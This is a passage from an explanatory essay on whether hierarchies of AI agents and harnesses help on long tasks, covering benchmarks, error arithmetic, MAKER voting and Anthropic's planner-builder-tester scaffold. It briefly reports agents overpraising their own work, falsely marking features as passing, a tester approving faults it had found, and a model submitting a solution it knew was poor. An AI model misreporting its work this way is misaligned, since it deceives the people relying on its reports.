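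| FrontierScience-Research | 25.0 | 31.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 74.0 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| SUPERChem (chemistry) | 65.2 | 66.8 | 68.8 | 73.4 |
| PRL-Bench (physics research) | 36.1 | 39.9 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

On BrowseComp, a simple hierarchy in which an agent sends out subagents scored 13 points higher than ReAct, and HTN-Orchestrate's extra tier added another 2.4. On PRL-Bench, the simple hierarchy did no better than ReAct, while HTN-Orchestrate scored 10 points higher. The choice of single agent also matters, since HTN-Orchestrate's lead on BrowseComp is 16 points over ReAct but 9 over DeepSeek Harness.

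Deng and colleagues tested which parts of the design helped by removing them one at a time and rerunning 200 BrowseComp questions. The full system scored 92.0%. Planning everything in advance lowered the score to 90.5% and raised the median completion time from 25 to 30 minutes. Replacing each group of workers with one agent lowered the score to 89.5% and made the planner rebuild its plan almost twice as often. The score was also 89.5% when the planner could not rebuild its plan.

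Each loss is three or five questions out of 200, and a score near 90% on that many questions has a standard error of about 2 points. Every ablation lowered the score, but none of the losses is convincing alone. The last loss could also come from having fewer workers, since without a second plan the system started an average of 19 per question instead of 23. Every variant kept a planner that assigned work to others, so the ablations do not isolate the effect of having a hierarchy.

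The systems also did different amounts of work. HTN-Orchestrate used 23 worker runs per question, while ReAct used one agent. Deng and colleagues set the workers to a lower reasoning effort, which offsets some of the difference but probably not most of it.

### Hierarchy or more spending?

Teams can use a very large number of tokens. A well-known example is Anthropic's 2025 research system, in which a lead agent sends out several searchers in parallel. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of 15 times as many tokens but don't state the baseline.

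One way to test whether a hierarchy is worth that much money is to give the single agent more than one attempt. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results that allow a rough version of this test. Its orchestrator can only delegate or finish, and never acts on the task itself. With one attempt each, it beat the single agent, ReAct, on all three benchmarks with all three models tested. The paper also reports how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, so ReAct's three attempts can be compared with the orchestrator's one.

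With Gemini 3 Flash, the orchestrator scored 80% on GAIA, a set of general research questions, against 66% for three attempts by ReAct, the single agent. It also led by 53% to 47% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the two tied at 82% on SWE-bench Verified. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, however, ReAct's three attempts won all six comparisons, including 87% to 76% on SWE-bench Verified with DeepSeek. The test somewhat favors ReAct, because picking the right attempt takes a test oracle or a good judge. Three attempts may also cost more or less than one orchestrated run. The orchestrator's lead on GAIA with Gemini is hard to attribute to extra attempts alone, since ReAct had three.

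Stricter comparisons have mostly been unfavorable to teams. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could produce several answers and combine them. For example, in an audited study by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents reached 71.5%. A simple vote on the five answers the agents had given before the debate reached 74.7% and took less computation.

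Much of this evidence concerns debates in which every agent reads the same question. *PACE* proves that, in that situation, messages between agents cannot add information about the answer and are only another way to use computation on it. Workers who read different web pages or company filings have new information to share, so the proof doesn't rule out gains on research tasks.

Single agents also do well on chains of reasoning, which is more worrying for hierarchy. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested three families of models on questions that combine several facts in sequence. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, a single agent consistently matched or beat the teams. The proposed explanation is that messages between agents lose information, as a worker's report can.

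*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of a planner, an executor and a critic with a single agent on simulated household tasks. Both had the same number of model calls for improving their instructions, a process that left the planner's and critic's instructions empty. The team succeeded on 76.9% of the test tasks and the single agent on 75.4%, a difference well within chance, although the team made 1.8 times as many calls during the test. All three roles used a 7-billion-parameter model, tiny by current standards, which may have been too weak to plan usefully for itself.

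### Which tasks benefit, and what that says about length

The clearest predictor of a gain is whether the parts of a task require different information and can proceed separately, as they can in financial analysis and web research but not in PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues tried to capture such differences by scoring each benchmark's complexity, but Finance Agent and PlanCraft scored almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.42. The score also took into account how badly teams had done on each benchmark, so it couldn't independently predict their results.

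Some planning tasks can suit teams of agents. *HiMAP-Travel* describes a hierarchy in which a coordinator divides a trip's budget among days and a separate agent plans each day. The hierarchy beat a sequential agent by 8.7 percentage points with the same model, training and tools, but the paper does not list token use among the things it matched. The days of a trip affect one another mainly through the budget and a rule against repeating places. A program checks both, and an agent that receives an impossible assignment can send it back. PlanCraft's steps are harder to separate, and there are too few of them to divide among agents.

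Kim and colleagues put more weight on another predictor, the single agent's success rate, and argue that teams stop helping once it exceeds about 45%. This makes sense, since a stronger agent leaves less room for improvement, but the evidence for a threshold is weaker than they suggest. The effect is statistically significant if the analysis treats all 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement as independent evidence (p = 0.004), but not if it allows for results on the same benchmark being related (p = 0.105). The second analysis still supports a less surprising finding, that systems do better on benchmarks where single agents already do well. A low single-agent success rate doesn't guarantee that a team will help either. On the three benchmarks where single agents averaged below 45%, the centralised team did better than the single agent on one, tied on another and did worse on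 the third.

Teams still help some better models. When Kim and colleagues tried newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the best team arrangement raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's score from 36% to 50%, but GPT-5.2's only from 45% to 48%. Opus 4.6 gained nothing from a separate planner on business software.

None of these studies reports a time horizon, and most of their tasks are short. Finance Agent questions take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. The single agents in the Google study averaged about seven turns, and the single agents tested on business software made roughly 9 to 15 tool calls per task. Like METR's test, these experiments therefore provide little evidence about projects long enough to overflow a context window. They mostly measure the benefits of searching more widely and checking more often. A fresh context can also help a single agent without a hierarchy.

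The success rates can be translated into time horizons, but these shouldn't be taken literally. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, as for the hypothetical agent described earlier, the centralised team's gain on Finance Agent would correspond to a horizon almost four times as long, and its loss on PlanCraft to one a quarter as long. The models and the hierarchy were the same in both cases. Any single figure for how much a hierarchy lengthens the time horizon would therefore depend heavily on how many of the test tasks can be divided among agents, like a financial analysis, and how many must be done in sequence, like a Minecraft recipe.

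## A million steps without an error: the arithmetic of splitting a task

In several of the experiments above, a single agent took only seven to fifteen steps per task. Even a very low error rate becomes a serious problem over a thousand steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task, the agent completes an n-step task with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right completes a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time.

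By the same formula, an agent can complete ln 0.5 / ln p steps half the time. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that an improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a benchmark of short tasks, can let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

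### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's time horizons. Ord's model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing, called the hazard rate, in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life. If it has a 50% chance of finishing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

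The model predicts that the 80% horizon will be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data.

The assumption of a constant hazard has not held up well. Ord abandoned it in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve's shape parameter equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is less than 1 if it declines. Hamilton's estimate was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

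But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that METR's curve cannot show that the hazard declines within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on hard tasks and 8 hours on easy ones, and that a suite contains equal numbers of both. On short tasks, most failures come from the hard ones. At 4 hours, the agent almost never completes a hard task but still completes 71% of the easy ones, so its overall success rate falls slowly from there. The hazard seems to decline, although it is constant within every task.

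Zhao proves that such a mixture can exactly reproduce METR's fitted curve whenever the slope β is 1 or less, as it was for 19 of 20 models in METR's newer data. At such slopes, the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, so Ord's 0.32 is too high for those models. Repeated runs of the same task can reveal more, under some strong assumptions. In those runs, Zhao found no evidence of a declining hazard and some evidence of a rising one for leading models. But in METR's newer data, the evidence of a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao counted only tasks with measured human times.

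This uncertainty matters when splitting a task into many parts, because a job with 100 dependent parts has even odds of success only if each part succeeds 99.3% of the time. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

### Splitting and checking

Splitting a task does not by itself prevent errors. Suppose the museum's catalogue has ten parts, an agent has a 90% chance of converting each one correctly, and all ten must be right. The chance of success is 0.9^10, or 35%, whether one agent does all ten parts or ten agents do one each.

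Splitting does allow each part to be checked before going on. Suppose a check catches 80% of failed parts, never rejects a good one, and allows one retry. The first attempt succeeds 90% of the time. In another 7.2% of cases, the first attempt fails, the check catches the failure, and the retry succeeds (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9). Each part now succeeds 97.2% of the time, and the whole catalogue 75% of the time. The agents do 8% more work, plus the work of checking.

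The same check is less useful when it is run only at the end. If an agent converts the whole catalogue and can start over once if the check finds a fault, the success rate rises from 35% to only 53%. The agent also does 52% more work on average, because a retry repeats the parts that were already correct.

These figures assume a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, which is not true of parts the agent always gets wrong.

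A single agent that stopped to check after each part would get the same benefit as a team. However, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that long tasks are difficult mainly because agents cannot see their own first error, rather than because they err often. That is a reason to have something other than the agent itself check its work.

### Models that err more after seeing their own errors

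So far, p has been fixed. If being part of a longer task makes a step harder, splitting the task can help even without a check.

Zhao tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. When a chain had 24 steps, the model got them all right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 573. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the difference. When Zhao gave the model the correct halfway value and asked for the second half as a separate task, its error rate fell to that of a short chain.

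Sinha and colleagues studied another cause, the model's own earlier mistakes. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The experimenters supplied the words and the dictionary, so the model needed no plan or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest Qwen and Gemma models in the main test got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them was more likely than not to have made an error by turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

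To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. When the history was free of errors, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the history alone barely reduced their accuracy. As the share of errors rose, their accuracy fell, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest it occurs because training teaches models to produce likely continuations of a text, and after many wrong answers another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

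The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a model that doesn't reason this way, deleting older turns from the record helped, but taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

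Later studies suggest that reasoning weakens the influence of earlier errors but does not always remove it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, this lowered the success rate of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 19%. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%, though GPT-5 did not get worse on another set of problems. On most benchmarks, models still did worse than usual even when told outright that the solution was wrong.

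*Pigeonholing* (2026), whose tests include Claude Sonnet 4.6, also reports that earlier errors can lead models to make mistakes on problems they would otherwise answer confidently. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that, within a single response, this effect is stronger in larger models.

Agents on longer tasks show a similar decline. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but so would longer records or harder steps near the end.

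These results favour context resets and short-lived workers, since an agent can't imitate errors it never sees. But earlier errors can still affect its results. For example, a new agent that receives a wrong running total will return a wrong total even if it adds correctly.

### MAKER: a new agent for every move

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme use of short-lived agents. Their system, MAKER, starts a new agent for every step and has several agents vote on each one. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had rarely managed more than five or six disks.

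Each agent receives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a simple strategy. If the previous move shifted the smallest disk, the agent should make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Otherwise it should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. The agent returns a single move and the resulting position, which an ordinary program passes to the next agent. MAKER has no planner, so it is not a hierarchy in the usual sense. It tests how much splitting and checking can achieve when the plan is supplied in advance.

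MAKER discards any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks the model again. Meyerson and colleagues had found that answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, and shorter answers about one time in a thousand. In one long answer, the model misread the position and contradicted itself until it ran out of tokens. Discarding such answers barely improved average accuracy, but it reduced the number of steps on which several agents were wrong at once.

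For each step, MAKER collects votes until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3 and GPT-4.1-mini, a cheap model without extended reasoning, it completed the puzzle without an error in more than three million model calls.

This would not be a long task by METR's measure, because a person could write a short program to solve it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that code can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to find out how many steps a language model could carry out reliably by itself.

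### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case because wrong votes that disagree are easier to beat. If k = 3 and the right answer wins by five votes to two, any particular order of those votes has probability p^5 × (1 − p)^2. Reversing every vote gives an order in which the wrong answer wins by five to two, with probability (1 − p)^5 × p^2. The first order is (p / (1 − p))^3 times as likely as the second.

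This factor is the same for every final score, because the winner always finishes exactly three votes ahead. In general, then, the odds that the right answer wins are (p / (1 − p))^k to 1, which gives a probability of

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

All s steps have to succeed, so the chance of completing the whole task is

(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

The table shows the result for a million steps when each vote is right 99% of the time.

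| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps in a million | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 102 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Increasing the required lead by one vote makes errors about 99 times rarer. A task 99 times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger, which is why k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. To succeed with probability t, MAKER needs a lead of about

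k = ln(s / (−ln t)) / ln(p / (1 − p))

rounded up. Since the error rate in the actual run was closer to 1 in 1,000, a lead of 3 was enough.

Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so reaching a lead of k takes about k / (2p − 1) votes per step. For a 90% chance of completing a million steps, an agent with p = 0.99 needs a lead of 4, which takes about 4 votes per step. An agent with p = 0.6 needs a lead of 40, which takes about 200. If p is below one half in this two-answer model, more voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

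The formula also shows why each agent does only one step. MAKER counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly, and answers that cover many steps will seldom match. At p = 0.99, a usable vote on the same work would cost about 2.7 times as much with 100 steps per agent as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

### Less regular tasks

Most long projects are much harder to split up this way. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the agents never had to decide how to divide the work or what to do next. A position in the puzzle also contains everything the next agent needs to know, whereas the museum agents have no such complete description of their work to pass on.

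Voting also requires errors to be reasonably independent. When GPT-4.1-mini attempted the same 10,000 random steps twice, it never got the same step wrong both times. Still, one step in the full run took 18 votes to settle. On that step, several agents mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk, and put disk 13 on it. They wrote the resulting position in two ways, so MAKER counted their votes as two separate wrong answers.

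Such shared errors are more common on harder questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 among repeated answers from the same model. Under a standard formula, N votes with correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses it to show that eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. At a correlation of 0.53, any number of votes is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

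In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested one-step agents with voting on Checkers Jumping, a less regular puzzle in which the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping them. They again supplied the strategy and required a lead of three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved a 143-move version 76% of the time and a 168-move version 16% of the time, but it never solved a 195-move version.

The model failed because it got a few hard steps wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. If 40% of votes go to the right answer and 60% to a single wrong one, requiring a lead of 3 votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of 10 selects it less than 2% of the time. One such step limits the success rate of the entire run. Whether a hard step comes up can matter more than the number of moves. With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved a 255-move version but solved a 288-move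 one 96% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by having agents predict eight moves ahead when the votes on a step disagree. The agents start from both the current position and the previous one, then use the predictions to vote on the current move. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. This raised o4-mini's success on the 195-move version from 0% to 76%, and GPT-5.2's on the 255-move version from 0% to 100%. On one version, however, a Qwen model did better with simple voting, at 100% compared with 84%. The best step size therefore depends on the model and is not always the smallest possible.

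In a small preliminary experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues also let agents divide the work. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces and combined the results. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of those with six digits.

Two 2026 systems for more open-ended work use larger pieces and different checks. *Stellar Colosseum*, built for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science, has agents divide a proof into a short list of substantial subproblems. They are told to "avoid tiny bookkeeping steps" and can revise the division after a verifier finds problems.

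*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaces voting with an agent that checks the claims in several finished attempts, using its own workspace and tools for gathering evidence. On five benchmarks of long tasks, with two leading models, it selected results better than the other methods tested. The checking agent still uses the same underlying model as the agents that did the work.

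## Building an application with a planner, a builder and a tester

Voting works when each step has one right answer, but many different programs could satisfy the same request for an application. An agent can still check the finished program by trying to use it. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic built a scaffold around this check, described in *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026). A planner writes a specification, a builder writes the program, and a tester clicks through it looking for faults.

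### How long builds go wrong

Rajasekaran wanted to fix problems that had persisted in Anthropic's earlier scaffolds. Models tend to lose coherence as the context window fills. Some also begin wrapping up early when the window appears to be nearly full, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". For example, the museum agent might convert 6,000 of 10,000 catalogue entries, then write a closing report because its record has grown long.

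Agents also often praise their own work when a person would find it mediocre. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk by two of Rajasekaran's colleagues, gives the example of a button that looks finished but has no working code behind it. A separate tester is also a language model and tends to be lenient too, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a tester strict than to make a builder critical of its own work.

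### Fresh agents and written notes

An earlier Anthropic scaffold used context resets to deal with the limits of the context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. According to ZenML's summary of the post, agents working under these conditions left features incomplete, duplicated work or declared the project finished too early.

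In the 2025 scaffold, an initialiser agent runs first. It writes a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests, and a script that starts the program. It also sets up a progress file and a git repository, which keeps a history of every change to the code. Each later session uses a new agent with an empty context window, which follows a fixed procedure:

1. Read the progress file, start the program and check that it still works.
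2. Choose one feature that does not yet pass.
3. Write the feature and try it out in a web browser.
4. If it works, save the change in git and mark the feature as passing.

The scaffold then keeps starting new agents until every feature passes. In an example from Prabaker and Wilson, a chat feature passes only if a message appears after the user sends it and is still there after the page reloads.

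Anthropic found that context anxiety can persist after compaction, and that compaction alone was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After a reset, the new agent can check some of the written notes by running the program, and a person can read and correct the notes. But if an agent wrongly marks a feature as passing, the next agent will probably skip that feature. A developer writing on slhck.info (2026) also prefers written handoffs to "invisible compaction".

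Agents can also manage memory within a single session. In *HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one agent set itself a subgoal, worked on it, and then replaced the detailed record of that work with a summary. It could retrieve the details later if needed. *HiAgent* tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on five kinds of task, such as stacking blocks, changing a tyre and mixing drinks, with a limit of 30 steps. The average success rate doubled from 21% to 42%, and the average context was 35% shorter.

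To see whether setting subgoals was enough by itself, they also tested an agent that set subgoals but kept its full record. Setting subgoals raised the success rate by 30 percentage points, and summarising finished subgoals added another 20. Those figures match only the tyre-changing task, where success rose from 10% to 60%. The sample was probably small, because removing both summaries and retrieval did less harm than removing summaries alone.

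HiAgent is evidence that better memory management can help without a second agent, but 30 steps is a very short run by current standards. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of memory management on longer coding tasks with four newer models. Memory management helped mainly by preventing runs from ending when the context window overflowed, and it helped less as the window grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Letting agents retrieve text that the scaffold had removed from the record did not improve accuracy, because they rarely used the option.

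### Planner, builder and tester

Rajasekaran's first version of the three-role scaffold used Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports that this model had largely stopped wrapping up early, so Rajasekaran dropped the context resets and relied on compaction.

The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious about features but to avoid technical detail, because a technical mistake in the specification would carry over into everything built from it. The earlier initialiser had this problem, since it could list hundreds of features and commit later agents to bad design decisions.

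The builder then works in stages, one feature at a time. Before each stage, it proposes what to build and how to verify it. The tester can object to weak tests or missing cases, and the two exchange files until they agree. In one project, the agreement for a single stage listed 27 criteria.

After the builder finishes a stage, the tester opens the application in a browser and uses it as a person would. It also checks the server and the database, then grades the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below a fixed threshold, the stage fails and the builder receives a list of faults to repair.

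Making the tester useful took several rounds of human work. At first it would find a real fault, dismiss it as minor, and approve the stage. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions.

This hierarchy is looser than one in which a planner assigns tasks to workers and revises the plan as they report back. Here the planner writes its specification once, and the builder and tester settle the details. Only one agent builds, so any improvement has to come from planning, dividing the work or checking it, not from building in parallel.

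### The game maker

Rajasekaran asked for a program for making simple retro video games, with editors for levels and sprites (the images of characters and objects) and a mode for playing the games. Opus 4.5 attempted this both alone and in the three-role scaffold. *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design*, a summary of the experiment, gives the times and costs.

| | One agent | Planner, builder and tester |
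|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Plan | None beyond the request | 16 features in ten stages |
| Sprite editor | Plausible but cramped | More features and easier to use |
| Playing a game | Characters appeared but did not respond to the keyboard | Playable, with faults |

The single agent's program looked reasonable until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. The code that defined the characters was not properly connected to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen showed this.

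The three agents' program had a working play mode and features that the request had not mentioned, such as sound, animation and an assistant that could design levels. It was still far from polished. A character could overlap the platform it landed on, and one level had a wall too high to jump over. Neither version made it clear that the user should create characters before building a level.

The tester found faults that a quick look would have missed. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, another summary, lists two. A tool that should have filled a rectangle placed tiles only where the mouse drag began and ended. Reordering the frames of an animation also failed, because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. Prabaker said the faulty server code had passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately.

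### One prompt and 22 times the money

The comparison is weak evidence that the three-role scaffold can complete longer tasks. It covers one prompt, with one reported run per arrangement, and the three-agent run cost about 22 times as much as the other.

For $200, the single agent could have made 22 attempts. If each had an independent 10% chance of producing a playable game, there would have been a 90% chance that at least one succeeded. Someone would still have needed to test the attempts to find the playable game, and the attempts might all have failed in the same way. It would have been cheaper to tell the single agent that the keyboard did not work and let it continue. Either approach would have made the comparison fairer, as with the matched budgets discussed earlier.

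The agents also received different instructions. The single agent did not get the 16-feature specification or the design guidance that Rajasekaran gave the planner. In a related experiment on web page design, the first attempts were noticeably better than pages made without special instructions, even before the tester gave feedback. Anthropic suggests that the written grading criteria caused this improvement, and a single agent can use those too.

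Rajasekaran adjusted the tester to share his own standards and then judged the results himself, so his verdict on layout and polish is hard to generalise. The working play mode is the most convincing part of the result, because whether a character moves when someone presses a key is much less a matter of taste.

*Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) tested a similar arrangement more broadly, putting three existing coding agents through repeated rounds of planning, coding and testing. On three software benchmarks, three rounds raised the agents' scores by an average of 52% over their standalone results. This is a relative gain, so a score of 20% would rise to about 30%. If the standalone agents had only one pass, some of the improvement may have come from more chances to repair the program.

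Careful comparisons of coding scaffolds are rare. Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, audited 246 software repositories and 57 publications and found almost no proper measurements. The main exception was a test of one model in eight scaffolds on only 25 tasks. The best scaffold solved 22 tasks (88%) and the worst solved 17 (68%). If the scaffolds were equally good and their results independent, chance alone would typically produce a gap about that large. All eight scaffolds were given the same tasks, which should reduce the effect of chance somewhat.

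### What Opus 4.6 made unnecessary

Rajasekaran then tried to make the scaffold cheaper. A drastically simplified version did not match the original's results, so Rajasekaran began removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this work, and more of the scaffold turned out to be unnecessary.

| Part of the scaffold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Between sessions | Dropped | Dropped |
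| Division into stages | One feature per session | One feature per stage | Dropped |
| Testing | By the builder itself | By a tester after each stage | By a tester after the whole build |
| Initial planning | By the initialiser | By the planner | By the planner |

The planner remained useful. Without it, the builder started coding too soon and produced an application with fewer features. The tester became less important because Opus 4.6 could reliably do more of the work alone.

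In the next test, the simplified scaffold built a browser-based music production program in about 4 hours for $124. The builder worked coherently for more than two hours without dividing the work into stages. This was a different project from the game maker, so the lower cost does not measure how much the simplification saved. Anthropic also does not report what Opus 4.6 built from the same request without a planner or tester.

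The tester still found substantial gaps. The record button did nothing, and users could not drag clips of music along the timeline. Recording still did not work after the first repairs. The finished program could produce a short song, but the tester could not hear it. Prabaker and Wilson's team thought the program was well developed but the music was poor.

Agents in these later runs would also abandon work that had stopped improving. Prabaker said the tester could ask for a fresh start. In METR's test, by contrast, Opus 4.5 submitted a solution it had recognised as poor. The separate tester or the newer model could account for the difference.

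Newer models also keep better notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares files that models wrote while playing a Pokémon game. One model recorded facts such as which caterpillar was poisonous. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had sorted its notes into directories and kept a separate file of lessons from its failures. An agent that can do this needs fewer instructions about what to write down, but it still needs somewhere to store its notes.

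### Returning to a single agent

*Building agents* (Anthropic, October 2026) advised companies to merge unneeded subagents into the main agent's loop. Many businesses had given each department its own subagent, so their systems resembled their organisation charts. One company's customer-facing agent relied on about a dozen specialist subagents, which made its answers slow and inconsistent in style.

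The alternative is a single agent with "skills", written instructions for particular jobs that it loads only when needed. In comparisons at several companies, Anthropic found that this design often gave better results than a team of subagents or one enormous set of instructions, frequently at a lower cost. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) adds that one customer measured about double the speed, but notes that Anthropic's article promotes the company's own tools and does not name the customers.

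Merging agents can cause new errors. In an example from KIberblick, a merged support agent became faster but answered a question about a delivery date without checking the shipping information. The old system would have sent the question to a shipping specialist.

OpenHands, which develops an open-source coding agent, had made a similar case by mid-2025. Its *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* argues that one agent with general-purpose tools can do most of what a team of specialists can. A developer can often combine ten agents' instructions into one set, because newer models accept much longer inputs.

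Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, made such a change to its assistant, Rovo. Rovo used to have a separate subagent for each product and an orchestrator that saw only the subagents' summaries. If a search failed, the orchestrator often had to infer why. In the new version, one agent calls all the tools directly and sees the original results and error messages. Atlassian reported that accuracy on difficult questions that required several tools rose from 71% to 77%.

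The old system had also received model updates, so newer models alone do not explain the improvement. But the new system could take up to 150 steps per task instead of only a few, and its time limit was 20 minutes instead of 10, so some of the six-point gain may come from these larger limits. In live use, a measure of user satisfaction rose by only 0.83%.

Atlassian still delegates when a question divides into independent lines of research. The main agent starts copies of itself, each with a clean context window, and combines their findings. Anthropic likewise recommends subagents for parallel work, for tasks where a crowded context measurably harms performance, and for cases where one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. It considers them effective for verification too, which is the tester's role in Rajasekaran's scaffold.

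These business assistants mostly handle requests that take much less time than building an application. Their results are good evidence against dividing agents by department, but weaker evidence against using a planner and tester on a project that takes hours.

### Does the useful boundary disappear or move?

The changes from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6 suggest that scaffolding helps less as models improve. A developer adds a part because a model cannot do something reliably, and the next model may not need it. Fan and colleagues found a related pattern when they varied whether a single agent kept a written plan. Planning made weaker models more accurate, but for stronger models it mainly reduced cost and barely changed accuracy.

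Naresh Jain's experiment in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026) shows a similar difference between a leading model and a cheaper one. Both built the same web service ten times with a scaffold and ten times without. The scaffold supplied precise specifications, worked examples and instructions for checking the result. A separate program then ran 178 hidden tests. According to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), GPT-6 Sol, the leading model, passed every test in all ten runs both with and without the scaffold, which only raised its cost per run from $0.41 to $2.68. The cheaper model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs without the scaffold and in all 10 with it. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, but the experiment covers only one task and does not test a team of agents.

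Rajasekaran instead concludes from the same trend that a better model makes the tester unnecessary on some tasks but also brings harder tasks within reach, where the tester may still help. The music program gives this view some support because Opus 4.6 no longer needed stages but still left out important functions until the tester found that they were missing.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng, 2026) describes single agents as still struggling with longer projects, such as writing a software library from scratch, which can involve dozens of interdependent subtasks. Geng's system divides such work among several agents and uses git to merge their changes. This is a step towards the planner-worker swarms that have built much larger programs.

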